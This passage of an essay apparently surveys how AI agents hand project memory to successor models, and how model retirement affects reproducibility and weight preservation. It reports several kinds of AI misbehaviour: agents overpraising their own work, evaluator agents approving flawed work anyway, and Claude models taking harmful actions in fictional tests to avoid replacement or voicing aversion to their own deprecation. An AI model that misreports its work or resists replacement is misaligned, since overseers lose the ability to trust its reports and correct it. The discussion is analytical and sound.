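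- **Raw history:** the full transcript, which the reader goes through for every question.
- **Search index:** the transcript cut into chunks, with a search that returns the eight closest to the question.
- **Notes:** prose summaries by the writer, up to a limit of 128 KiB.
- **Fixed schema:** claims with a set structure, such as "project A, deadline, Friday". The researchers chose the permitted relations in advance, and the writer filled in the values.

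| Format | Writer | Accuracy, Llama reading | Accuracy, Qwen reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | None | 71% | 91% |
| Search index | None | 53% | 56% |
| Notes | Llama | 38% | 34% |
| Notes | Qwen | 48% | 47% |
| Fixed schema | Llama | 85% | 99% |
| Fixed schema | Qwen | 84% | 99% |

To measure a handover, they divide the reader's accuracy with inherited memory by its accuracy with memory it wrote itself, after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

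$$\text{retained performance} = \frac{\text{accuracy with inherited memory} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy with own memory} - \text{chance}}$$

The codes are random, so guessing would score practically zero. Qwen scored 0.339 with Llama's notes and 0.472 with its own, so it retained about 72% of its score. Llama did better with Qwen's notes (0.475) than with its own (0.376), which gives 126%.

The two figures average 99%, so there is little sign of an effect on average. Before the main experiment, Goyal and Ray predicted that inherited notes would cause an average loss of more than five points across both directions, and the results did not support this. The case for a loss therefore depends on looking at each direction separately. Both differences are far larger than the measurement uncertainty, so they are probably real for these two models.

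The table also suggests why the directions differ. Accuracy was 47% or 48% with Qwen's notes, whichever model read them, and 34% or 38% with Llama's. Most of the difference comes from which model wrote the notes, and little from whether the reader was used to their style. In an earlier check with a larger size limit, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the evidence needed for the answers, while Llama's kept 64% and took up more space. Goyal and Ray also had each model rewrite the other's notes in its own style, and accuracy fell slightly.

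They then gave the readers the right stored items, and after that the original events, to find where the errors began. Readers using notes fell 58 points short of a perfect score. About 47 of those points were lost in writing the notes, 4 in finding the right one and 8 in using the evidence. In a real upgrade the old model is usually the weaker one, so the handoff would usually run in the direction in which Qwen lost.

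Accuracy with the fixed schema changed by less than 0.2 points in either direction when the writer changed. But this was close to an ideal case, because Goyal and Ray took the schema from the same fields that generated the histories, so every fact had a place in it. Readers also used different methods to look up schema entries and notes, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

### When half the index is out of date

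A search index can fail in a handover even if nobody touches the text. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The search turns the question $q$ into a vector too and ranks each chunk $d$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The ranking is reliable only if the same embedding model produced both vectors. Goyal and Ray replaced an embedding model with a later version of itself. Both versions produce 1,024 numbers per chunk, so a database accepts a mixture of old and new vectors without an error. Accuracy was 42.6% with the old index, 47.5% after half the vectors were recalculated, and 54.5% after all of them were. Recalculating half the vectors therefore gave less than half of the full gain.

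The mixed index still outperformed the old one, and recalculating a whole history cost about 1.3 cents. But if nobody notices the problem, a record of a failed approach in a large archive could stay readable on disk while searches return it less and less often. An agent that searches for earlier attempts and finds none will reasonably conclude that nobody has tried the approach.

### Repairing notes after the handover

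A team may discover after an upgrade that the inherited notes are poor. Goyal and Ray tested two repairs with equal budgets. The new model either rewrote the notes using only the notes themselves or wrote new ones from the original history. A repair succeeded if it restored at least 90% of the accuracy the new model got from memory built for it from scratch.

Rewriting from the notes alone failed for all 48 histories in both directions. With the original history, Qwen recovered 34 of 48 at a median cost of about $0.76, while Llama recovered none because every attempt reached its output limit before finishing. A larger limit might have helped. Llama would apparently have done better using Qwen's notes unchanged, since it scored higher with them than with its own in the first experiment. When Llama rewrote notes for style, it dropped exact identifiers 46% of the time.

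The first failure is partly a matter of logic, because no model can restore a random code that the notes omit. A capable successor could sometimes work out a missing research finding, but it would have to repeat work that the notes should have spared it. Keeping the original history also creates privacy and security risks, and Goyal and Ray recommend encrypted copies with limited access and a deletion schedule.

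Both models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. They come from different companies, so neither is the other's successor. The histories fitted easily into both context windows. Current models would presumably write better notes, but we can't tell from the study how much better.

### When the successor also edits the memory

In most long projects the new model does more than read. It takes over the file and starts to change it. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, first posted in May and later extended to newer models, followed ten memory systems through 50 sessions of conversation. All the facts they tested appeared in the first eight sessions, and they asked the same questions again as the history grew. Four of the set-ups show the pattern:

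| How the memory works | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 8% | 94% | 97% |
| Search over the raw history | 58% | 62% | 69% |
| Notebook that the model edits | 19% | 87% | 92% |
| Summary that the model keeps condensing | 7% | 2% | 8% |

The figures are the share of early facts that the agent got right after 50 sessions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model improves only the stages it performs. In the notebook, the model decides what to write and what to delete, so a better model helps a great deal. In the search system, the index determines which passages reach the model, so a better model can't make up for passages the index misses. The condensed summary is limited to about 2% of the words it replaces, and no model they tested could keep the early facts within that limit.

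They also replaced the writing model at session 30, leaving the stored memory and the reader unchanged. When GPT-6 Luna took over a notebook from GPT-4o mini, 21 percentage points more of the stored facts survived to session 50 than if GPT-4o mini had carried on. In the opposite direction, 18 points fewer survived. Results varied a lot between histories. Replacing the writing model had little effect on stores that kept the raw text or extracted separate items from it.

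An upgrade can also cause facts to be lost. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a condensed summary from the older Haiku 4.5, the share of stored facts that survived was 64 percentage points lower than if Haiku 4.5 had continued. The newer model was much worse at keeping facts in this kind of memory, although it was better at most other things in the study. A project that lets a successor model tidy its archive therefore risks losing facts, even if the successor is more capable overall.

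A model can lose a fact it has already recorded. In one run, a user mentioned early on being loyal to a certain cosmetics brand. GPT-6 Luna kept this in its summary, but as the summary grew, the line moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. The program cut overlong summaries from the end, and by session 35 the line was gone. In another run, GPT-4o mini recorded the same brand as a shop, and some sessions later it deleted 86 notes in a single update and kept five. Records of failed approaches would be vulnerable to the same errors, because an agent often writes them once, early in a project, and nobody mentions them again.

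### Whether a strong successor needs only the raw logs

These results seem to favour keeping every log and letting the next model work out what matters. Both models in Goyal and Ray's study did about twice as well with the raw history as with notes. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 had almost no trouble finding a single fact in a history of about 122,000 tokens.

Models may have more trouble with facts that must be pieced together from several places. Zhu and colleagues ran a longer test of 200 sessions, in which some details changed repeatedly, and gave GPT-6 Luna the complete history.

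| Versions of the detail so far | Names the current one | Names the previous one | Counts the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 20 | 94% | 78% | 17% |
| 30 | 83% | 64% | 6% |

A researcher who inherits a project routinely asks questions like these, such as how many separate attempts an approach has had or what the team believed before the latest revision. How much weight to give a repeated failure depends on the number of separate attempts. However, GPT-6 Luna had to answer in one step, at a low reasoning setting and without tools. An agent that could write a short program to count the entries might get nearly all of them right, so the result is a better argument against reading a log from top to bottom than against keeping one.

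Length is another difficulty. If a project added 122,000 tokens a year for 30 years, its log would reach about 3.7 million tokens, more than eight times the longest history in the study. Agents that run code all day produce far more. A successor would have to search the log, which requires knowing what to search for. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they replaced a direct question with a request that depended on the same fact, such as drafting an email to "my gym". Most of the wrong replies still looked complete. An agent told to make the solver faster has the same problem, because the request doesn't mention Tsit5.

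In Goyal and Ray's experiment, the schema produced more accurate results than the raw log. Llama scored 85% with the schema and 71% with the log, and Qwen scored 99% and 91%. A log can also preserve mistakes. If the agent misdiagnosed a failure, as the puzzle-playing agents did, the log contains the wrong diagnosis along with the events, and the successor has to notice the discrepancy.

On this evidence, a project should keep its raw logs but not expect a successor to rely on them alone. A short record that lists the important failures and links to the relevant parts of the log would let an agent find those failures without having to guess that they exist. The test Gao and colleagues proposed would show how much such records help.

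### An agent that changed what it stored

The experiments so far used memory designs fixed in advance. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an agent redesign its memory as it worked. Organon, released in October, searches for better programs on tasks with a numerical score, such as packing circles or speeding up code for graphics chips. A main agent keeps the project's history and sends out workers that each write one candidate program. The main agent had up to 100 attempts per task, and it revised what its memory stored or passed on in all 21 runs.

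Many of the revisions fixed faults that are easy to overlook. In one run, the memory kept the last 2,000 characters of each worker's report. The agent noticed that reports usually opened with their main points, and switched to keeping the first 6,000. In another, the digest of past attempts copied only the first line of each report. That line was always the same remark about verification, so the memory looked full but told workers nothing useful. Elsewhere, the agent started storing each report with its score, so that later workers could tell which changes had worked and which only sounded plausible.

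The most useful lesson for a handover comes from the circle-packing run, which tried to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. The memory held only programs, and the best program's output depended on how long it ran. It had once scored 2.62857, but two reruns gave 2.62756 and 2.62868. After 17 attempts with almost no progress, the agent saved the best arrangement as a list of centres and radii, checked that it was valid, and gave it to every later worker. The total rose from 2.6287 to 2.6353, slightly below what two rival systems found. A successor to any project is safer with both the result and the method that produced it, in case the method no longer gives the same answer.

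Ahmed and colleagues did not run a version with the memory held fixed, so it is unknown how much these revisions contributed. They also did not hand a project over to a new main agent. The closest case was a mathematics task in which a quarter of the workers used a different DeepSeek model from the rest. One of those workers produced the best result by improving a program that the usual model had written. This shows that such a handover can work, but not how often it does.

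Organon could also detect that its memory was failing when scores stopped rising or workers repeated one another, but work on an open question may produce no such signal for years.

### What probably applies to open questions

All the memory tests described here used questions with one correct answer that appeared in the history or followed from it. Some of their findings should hold for any content. A conjecture is as easy to lose in a mixed search index as a deadline, and a later model can't recover an experimental setting from notes that leave it out. The writer's ability will probably matter more for research than for simple facts, because deciding which detail of a failed experiment will be useful later is harder than copying a code.

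The fixed schema's success is the result least likely to carry over. For the solver, a schema could easily hold the date, the model, the code version, the cosmological settings, the size of the mismatch and the two suspected stages of the calculation. But if the real cause is that someone ran CLASS with the wrong settings, the schema has no place for that cause, and an agent filling in the form might choose one of the two stages anyway. A researcher's reasons for suspecting one stage more than the other don't fit into a relation and a value either.

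Gao and colleagues propose a compromise in which a record has fixed fields for conditions, provenance and status, while the claim itself can take any form. Goyal and Ray's results suggest that the fixed fields would survive a change of model well and that how well the free text survived would depend on who wrote it, but this is a guess because nobody has tested such records in a handover. A field can become too narrow as a subject changes, so a schema meant to last for decades would need version numbers and a way to add new fields without rewriting old entries.

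Several abilities that matter for open questions have had no handover test at all:

- stating which answers remain possible, without choosing one
- distinguishing the writer's guess from something it measured
- judging whether an old failure still counts under new conditions
- preserving all of this through many handovers, since these experiments changed the model only once

A researcher could test the first three with questions that have since been settled. The Erdős problems solved in October 2026 would suit models whose training ended before then. One group of agents would get raw logs of earlier attempts, another would get notes, and a third would get structured records with links to the logs. The researcher would ask each agent what was still open and what it would try next, then let it work and count how often it repeated a known dead end. The logs would have to come from real attempts,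 including bad ones, because a tidy synthetic history would make the test too easy.

### How laboratories hand over long projects

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how its agents pass work on. Its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, addresses the problem of making steady progress across many context windows. In the solution described by AI Engineer (2026), a first agent turns a request, such as "build a browser", into a list of features, a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores every version of the code. A flag on each feature shows whether it passes its tests. The team kept the list in JSON, a rigid format for structured data, because its models were less likely to overwrite it. This fits the finding that fixed structures depend less on the model that handles them.

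The solver project used a similar arrangement. Mishra-Sharma put the plan in a file that the agent could edit as it learned more. He also told the agent to run the tests and then save its code after every meaningful piece of work. A later model inherits the history of the code, including versions from before a mistake, and can run the tests itself instead of trusting the notes.

In a later post, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April, an engineer at Anthropic compares two ways to continue an agent's work when the context window fills up. Compaction summarises the earlier conversation so that the same agent can carry on. A reset starts a fresh agent with an empty window and a handover document that describes the current state and the next steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush its work as it neared what it took to be the limit, and compaction did not fix this, so the engineer used resets. Claude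 Opus 4.5 largely did not rush, so the engineer removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, dividing the work into short sprints became unnecessary too.

The engineer first cut the harness back drastically, but then could not match the earlier results or tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. A note beside each workaround, naming the model that needed it and the behaviour it corrected, would have made this easier.

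The same post reports that agents tended to praise their own work even when it was mediocre. A separate evaluating agent was easier to make strict, but early versions found real faults and then came up with reasons to approve the work anyway. If an outgoing agent grades its own results in a handover document, the grades are therefore likely to be too optimistic, and someone else should check the entries marked as finished.

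Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes the service that comes closest to keeping everything. It stores a log of each session outside both the model and the harness. Programs can add to the log but not change existing entries, and a new harness can fetch any part of it. The engineers chose this design because every way of shortening a context involves "irreversible decisions about what to keep", and they could not predict what future models would need. The design protects the log from a crash and from a successor that edits too freely, but whether the log lasts for decades depends on who pays for the storage and whether the company still exists.

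These posts explain what helped agents finish software, but none of them measures how much a successor loses. Software also has tests, which many open questions lack. On an open question, a "not passing" flag could mean nobody has started, three approaches have failed, or two answers are still possible. A research team could borrow the feature list but would need to replace the flag with the remaining answers, the failed approaches and the next useful test.

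The team could also test a handover before relying on it. Goyal and Ray found that 20 questions predicted a reader's accuracy on the other 140 with an average error of about 10 points. That is too imprecise to justify approving a migration, but it is enough to stop a bad one. For the solver, people who know the project could write 20 questions about its failures and unresolved faults and put them to the new model. They could then look up every wrong answer in the log while the old model is still available to rerun the work.

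## What is kept when a model is retired

A team that reruns an old model to check its notes is using the model as a research instrument. Many published studies also depend on AI models, either to process data or as the subject of the research. A laboratory usually owns its microscope, but most leading AI models run only on computers controlled by their developers, who decide when to retire the models.

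### Published research on models that are gone

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, measured how common this problem is in computational linguistics. They used a language model to list every model used in 74,029 papers published since 2018, then compared the lists with the companies' retirement dates. Of these papers, 20,575 used at least one closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, the companies had deprecated at least one of the versions used in 71.6% of those papers, and had shut down at least one in 34.3%.

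Many studies use several models, so losing one doesn't always prevent a useful replication. Only 1,348 papers, or about 7%, had lost every major closed model they used.

The figures were already too low by the time the paper appeared in November. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October as the shutdown date for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 alone appears in 6,513 of the papers, so the share that used a shut-down model is now probably well above a third. GPT-4o appears in almost as many, and OpenAI plans to shut down its remaining versions on 14 January 2027.

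Only 14% of mentions of closed models included an exact version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. "GPT-4" could refer to any of several versions, which may behave differently. Even if OpenAI brought them all back, a reader of most of these papers wouldn't know which one to test.

Medical research has a similar problem. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched 61,077 abstracts and found 8,931 cases in which a paper used one of the 50 most popular models. In 41.6% of these cases, the developer had retired the model before the paper came out or planned to retire it within two years of publication. Journals publish slowly compared with how long models stay available. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it, as did 43 of the 101 that used Google's Gemini 1.5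 Pro.

This estimate is also too low now, because it treated GPT-4o as having no retirement date. Wolfrath and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o to read the abstracts. OpenAI will withdraw that version in January, though Microsoft's Azure service, where they ran it, may keep it longer. Dong and colleagues used Gemma 4, which anyone can download, so other researchers should be able to repeat their extraction for years.

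Neither audit shows that any finding is wrong. Dong and colleagues did not record what the researchers had used each model for, and whether a finding can still be checked depends on that use. If GPT-4 sorted 10,000 comments by topic, another model can sort them again and people can check a sample. But if a study found that GPT-4 gave men and women different advice, nobody can confirm that without GPT-4. When Florian Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce software engineering studies that used OpenAI models, they could not fully reproduce any, and deprecation was only one of several causes.

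### What saved outputs can rescue

Ten of the fifteen models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) were no longer available by 17 August 2026, including four of the main eight. Sarkar had asked those eight to list the rules in a prompt, and had repeated the same request to see whether the list changed, which it often did. The measurements took place between 30 May and 11 June.

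The weights of these models still existed, because their developers had published them. But Sarkar had used the models through one commercial hosting service, which had withdrawn them. Anyone who wanted to repeat the work would have to run the models elsewhere, where different settings could change the results.

Sarkar had saved 293 of the raw answers, which were enough to reveal several weaknesses in the original analysis without any new requests to a model. Some prompts had gone to the same model in more than one round of testing, and two reasonable ways of combining the rounds gave different results for four of the eight models. Sarkar also compared the answers with the prompts and found that almost one in five of the rules that models had labelled as copied from the prompt were not marked there.

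The saved answers included none from one DeepSeek model, because all 27 logged requests to it had failed. Sarkar had concluded that DeepSeek's models could not be reached through the service. Later, Sarkar noticed that the test software stopped waiting after 60 seconds, which may have been too short for a model that reasons at length before answering. By then the service had withdrawn the model, so Sarkar retracted the conclusion and left the cause unresolved. Someone who inherits a record of a failed approach could easily be in the same position, with a good idea of what went wrong but no way to test it.

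Saved outputs are also limited by their number. Suppose a retired model behaved badly in 30 of 100 saved conversations, and its successor does so in 20 of 100. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it could vary by chance, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})}{n_{\text{old}}} + \frac{p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})}{n_{\text{new}}}}$$

where $p$ is the rate of bad behaviour and $n$ the number of conversations. Here it comes to about 6 percentage points, so a difference of 10 points could well be luck. A researcher can run the successor as often as the budget allows, but the standard error will never fall below 4.6 points, because nobody can add to the old sample. With 1,000 conversations from each model it would have been about 2 points. The time to collect a large sample is before the model is retired, even if nobody yet knows what they will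 want to compare.

### Checklists and substitutes

Dong and colleagues propose that authors complete a checklist for every model they use. They would report the exact version, the service they used to access it, whether the developer has announced a retirement date, and roughly how much they used the model and what that cost. They would also have to explain how anyone could repeat the work after the model is gone. They could publish the raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or state that exact replication will be impossible.

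With the raw outputs, others can recheck the analysis, as Sarkar did, but they can't ask the model anything new. A statement that replication will be impossible preserves nothing, though it is honest and may prompt a reviewer to ask for more.

An open-weight substitute is the most useful option when the model is only a tool. Researchers run the experiment on both models while the closed one is still available, and later researchers can then start from the open one. Satellite scientists did something similar in 2002, when the sea-level satellite Jason-1 spent several months flying about a minute ahead of its predecessor, TOPEX/Poseidon, so that they could measure the difference between the two instruments and join their records. But an altimeter measures one quantity, while two language models may agree on one task and differ widely on the next, so the comparison has to use the same task as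 the study. An open model also can't replace a closed one whose own behaviour is the subject of the study.

For work that must remain repeatable for a long time, such as support for clinical guidelines, Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models and archiving the weights alongside the paper. This is practical for most of the open models that researchers use. The median model size in Dong's survey was 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

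Dong and colleagues worry that a long checklist would burden researchers with few resources, and that reviewers might hold low spending against them. They therefore want reviewers to treat the items as things to report, not as grounds for rejection. A checklist covers only published papers, and most failed approaches are never published, so a project's team has to record the same details in its own files.

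### What the companies promise

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and from then on of every model it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. When Anthropic deprecates a model, it will also interview the model, write a report on its deployment, and store the report with the weights. In *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, called these steps excellent and said they went beyond anything at other laboratories, but that much remained to be done.

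Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model and researchers can apply for API access. The company chose Opus 3 because many users were fond of it and researchers found it interesting. It has not promised to do the same for other models.

Requests to other retired models fail. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and in practice little more. It deprecated Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026 and will retire it 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. Active models have an earliest possible retirement date but can remain active past it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still active in late November, six weeks after its date. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude models and set some of their own retirement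 schedules, so a model may remain available through them after Anthropic has withdrawn it.

OpenAI promises more notice, with a minimum of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised versions, though it may withdraw preview models with about two weeks' notice. It may also move faster for safety or legal reasons. However, it announced the January shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead, and its list of deprecations doesn't give a reason for the shorter notice. OpenAI says developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, though a university might struggle to afford it.

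Google's developer pages list a shutdown date, or the earliest possible one, for each Gemini model. Baseten, which hosts open-weight models, gives only 30 days' notice, but customers can then move to a private deployment of the same weights. Neither Google nor the other companies above offer this option.

| Company | Minimum notice | Use after retirement | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | None, except for Opus 3 | Kept for at least the life of the company |
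| OpenAI | Six months, three months or about two weeks, depending on the model | Paid dedicated capacity in some cases | No promise in its deprecation policy |
| Google | Dates listed model by model | No general offer | No promise in its deprecation pages |
| Baseten | 30 days | Customers can run the same weights privately | Already public |

A model can also disappear from one product and remain in another. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February but left it in the API. It had also withdrawn the model in 2025, then restored it after users complained. Researchers who customise a model also lose their version when OpenAI shuts down the model it is based on. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, where developers kept and ran their tests, to close on 30 November 2026. Anyone who hadn't moved their tests by then could have lost the ones they needed to compare an old model with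 a new one.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies to keep documents about their models, but not the models themselves. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, to maintain technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, including the main design choices and the reasons for them. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request.

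The article doesn't specify how long a developer has to keep this documentation. Under Article 54, a company from outside the EU must appoint a representative, who has to keep a copy for ten years after the model's release. The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers who sign its transparency chapter agree to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years from release. Another chapter, for the most powerful models, requires signatories to keep descriptions of safety tests and protective measures for ten years, and information about serious incidents for at least five. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused.

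The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 18 requires their technical documentation to be kept for ten years, but automatically generated logs generally have to be kept for only six months.

The Act does not cover models that a developer builds only for scientific research. It also exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duty, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but the weights of these models are public anyway.

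Ten years from release is a short time for a hard research question, and a developer that retires a model after 15 months could discard the documentation less than nine years later. Most researchers will never see the documentation anyway, because it goes to regulators, who have to keep it confidential. It describes how the developer made and tested the model, and doesn't include what an agent tried while working on a researcher's Boltzmann solver.

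### Stored weights and usable access

Storing a model is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would cost about $550 a year at $23 per terabyte per month. Running it costs far more because its weights have to stay in the memory of expensive chips. If enough chips to hold this model rented for $100 an hour, keeping it ready all year would cost $876,000, even if nobody used it. This is roughly why Anthropic argues that the cost of public access rises in proportion to the number of models it serves.

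In *On Deprecations* (2025), Tessera and Janus dispute this. They founded Anima Labs, a research group that opposes model retirements. They think most of the cost is software maintenance, that capacity can shrink as demand for an old model falls, and that cloud companies or an independent foundation could take over the work. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the companies' accounts.

Researchers don't need constant access to a model, however. At the same assumed price, keeping an old model loaded for one week a year would cost about $17,000. Researchers could submit experiments in advance, as astronomers apply for telescope time. None of the policies described here includes such an arrangement, though access to Opus 3 on request comes closest.

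A yearly run would also show whether the stored model still works. Weights are useless without the code that defines the network, the tokenizer that converts text into tokens, and software that runs on current chips. Anthropic's promise mentions only the weights, although its aim of being able to bring models back implies keeping the rest. If nobody runs the model for twenty years, engineers may find that they still have the weights but have lost a necessary piece of software because it didn't seem worth saving. Similarly, the original makers of Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, didn't know that an impurity was essential to it, which made the material hard to reproduce later.

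Even a working copy might not restore what earlier researchers tested. More than 3,600 of the papers in Dong's survey name "ChatGPT" as a model, but ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI has often changed its underlying model, hidden instructions and tools.

If a company promises to keep a model's weights only for as long as the company exists, they could be lost when it fails. Bankruptcies were among the reasons that records of landfill sites disappeared. A copy held by a national library or another independent archive would protect against this, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

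### Whether every model should be kept

Anthropic lists four drawbacks of retiring models. Researchers lose a model they could compare with newer ones, and users lose one they value. In fictional tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object. Most speculatively, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

The research reason seems the least controversial, and it is enough to justify storing most weights, given how little storage costs. Häggström (2025), in *On model weight preservation*, accepts it but thinks Anthropic should not have made an unconditional promise. If the company discovers months after release that a model can help people make biological weapons, it may need to destroy every copy, in case somebody steals the weights or the model copies itself elsewhere. Häggström also rejects preserving weights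 as a way to keep models from resisting shutdown, because a company that has to placate a model to stay safe should not have released it.

Safety researchers would particularly want to study a dangerous model. A reader of Häggström's post suggested keeping such a model for a limited time on computers with no network connection and then deleting it. If the company had to delete the weights, it could still keep the test results and a description of how it made the model, provided these would not help somebody rebuild it.

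Tessera and Janus of Anima Labs object that retirement closes off options while people still understand very little about these systems, and that the ability to bring a model back is worth little if nobody ever does. They add that stored weights don't preserve what grew up around a model, including its users' expertise. Researchers who have worked with a model for a year know which of its answers to distrust, and they lose that skill when they stop using it.

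The group's most recent objection is Fiora Starlight's *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026), which reports that older Claude models show a strong aversion to their own deprecation and that newer ones show less. Starlight suspects that newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer in ways that damage them. Starlight describes the essay as unfinished, and the group's founders had not reviewed it. Both findings could have other explanations, because what a model writes about its own retirement depends heavily on its training and on how somebody asks.

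Even if a model did have interests, storing its weights might not benefit it. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, compares storing weights to keeping a person's DNA. Someone could later use the DNA to create a person with the same genes, but the original person would not have survived. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because weights encode a model's psychology and DNA doesn't encode a person's. It still supports Anthropic's promise as a good precedent.

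### What a retirement interview can recover

When Anthropic retires a model, it interviews the model about its development, use and deployment, and records any preferences it expresses about future models. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview procedure and more help for users who would miss a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, a page of advice for those users. Companies often interview departing employees partly to find out what they know, but nothing in the published descriptions of Anthropic's interviews suggests that interviewers ask about unsolved research problems or failed approaches.

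Asking a retiring model about its past projects would reveal little. A departing engineer can remember why a project abandoned a method three years ago, but a model's weights contain nothing about its deployment. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 3 details of how people had used it and responded to it before the model commented on its deployment. If an interviewer asked Opus 4.6 why the solver project dropped Tsit5 but didn't supply the progress file, the model might well answer correctly, because stiffness is the obvious guess, but the interviewer couldn't tell that guess from a memory.

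An interviewer could give the old model the project's logs and ask what remains unresolved. The model might write a useful summary, but a newer model could read the same logs and would probably write a better one. Goyal and Ray found no sign that a model benefits from notes in its own style, so the old model has no obvious advantage in interpreting what it wrote. Anthropic also warns that a model's answers can depend on the context of the interview and on whether it trusts the company.

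No successor can behave exactly as the old model did, so the weeks before retirement are better spent running experiments than asking questions. A team could rerun the failures it considers most important, varying one condition at a time, and save every output. It could also repeat the tests behind findings that depend on a particular model. Outsiders can no longer do this for most of the alignment record set out earlier, because Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026.

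The team should also measure how capable the old model is, so that later readers know how much weight to give its failed attempts. It can test the model on similar problems that people have already solved, after checking that the model can't recall the answers. Sixty days is enough time for this if the team has chosen the problems in advance.
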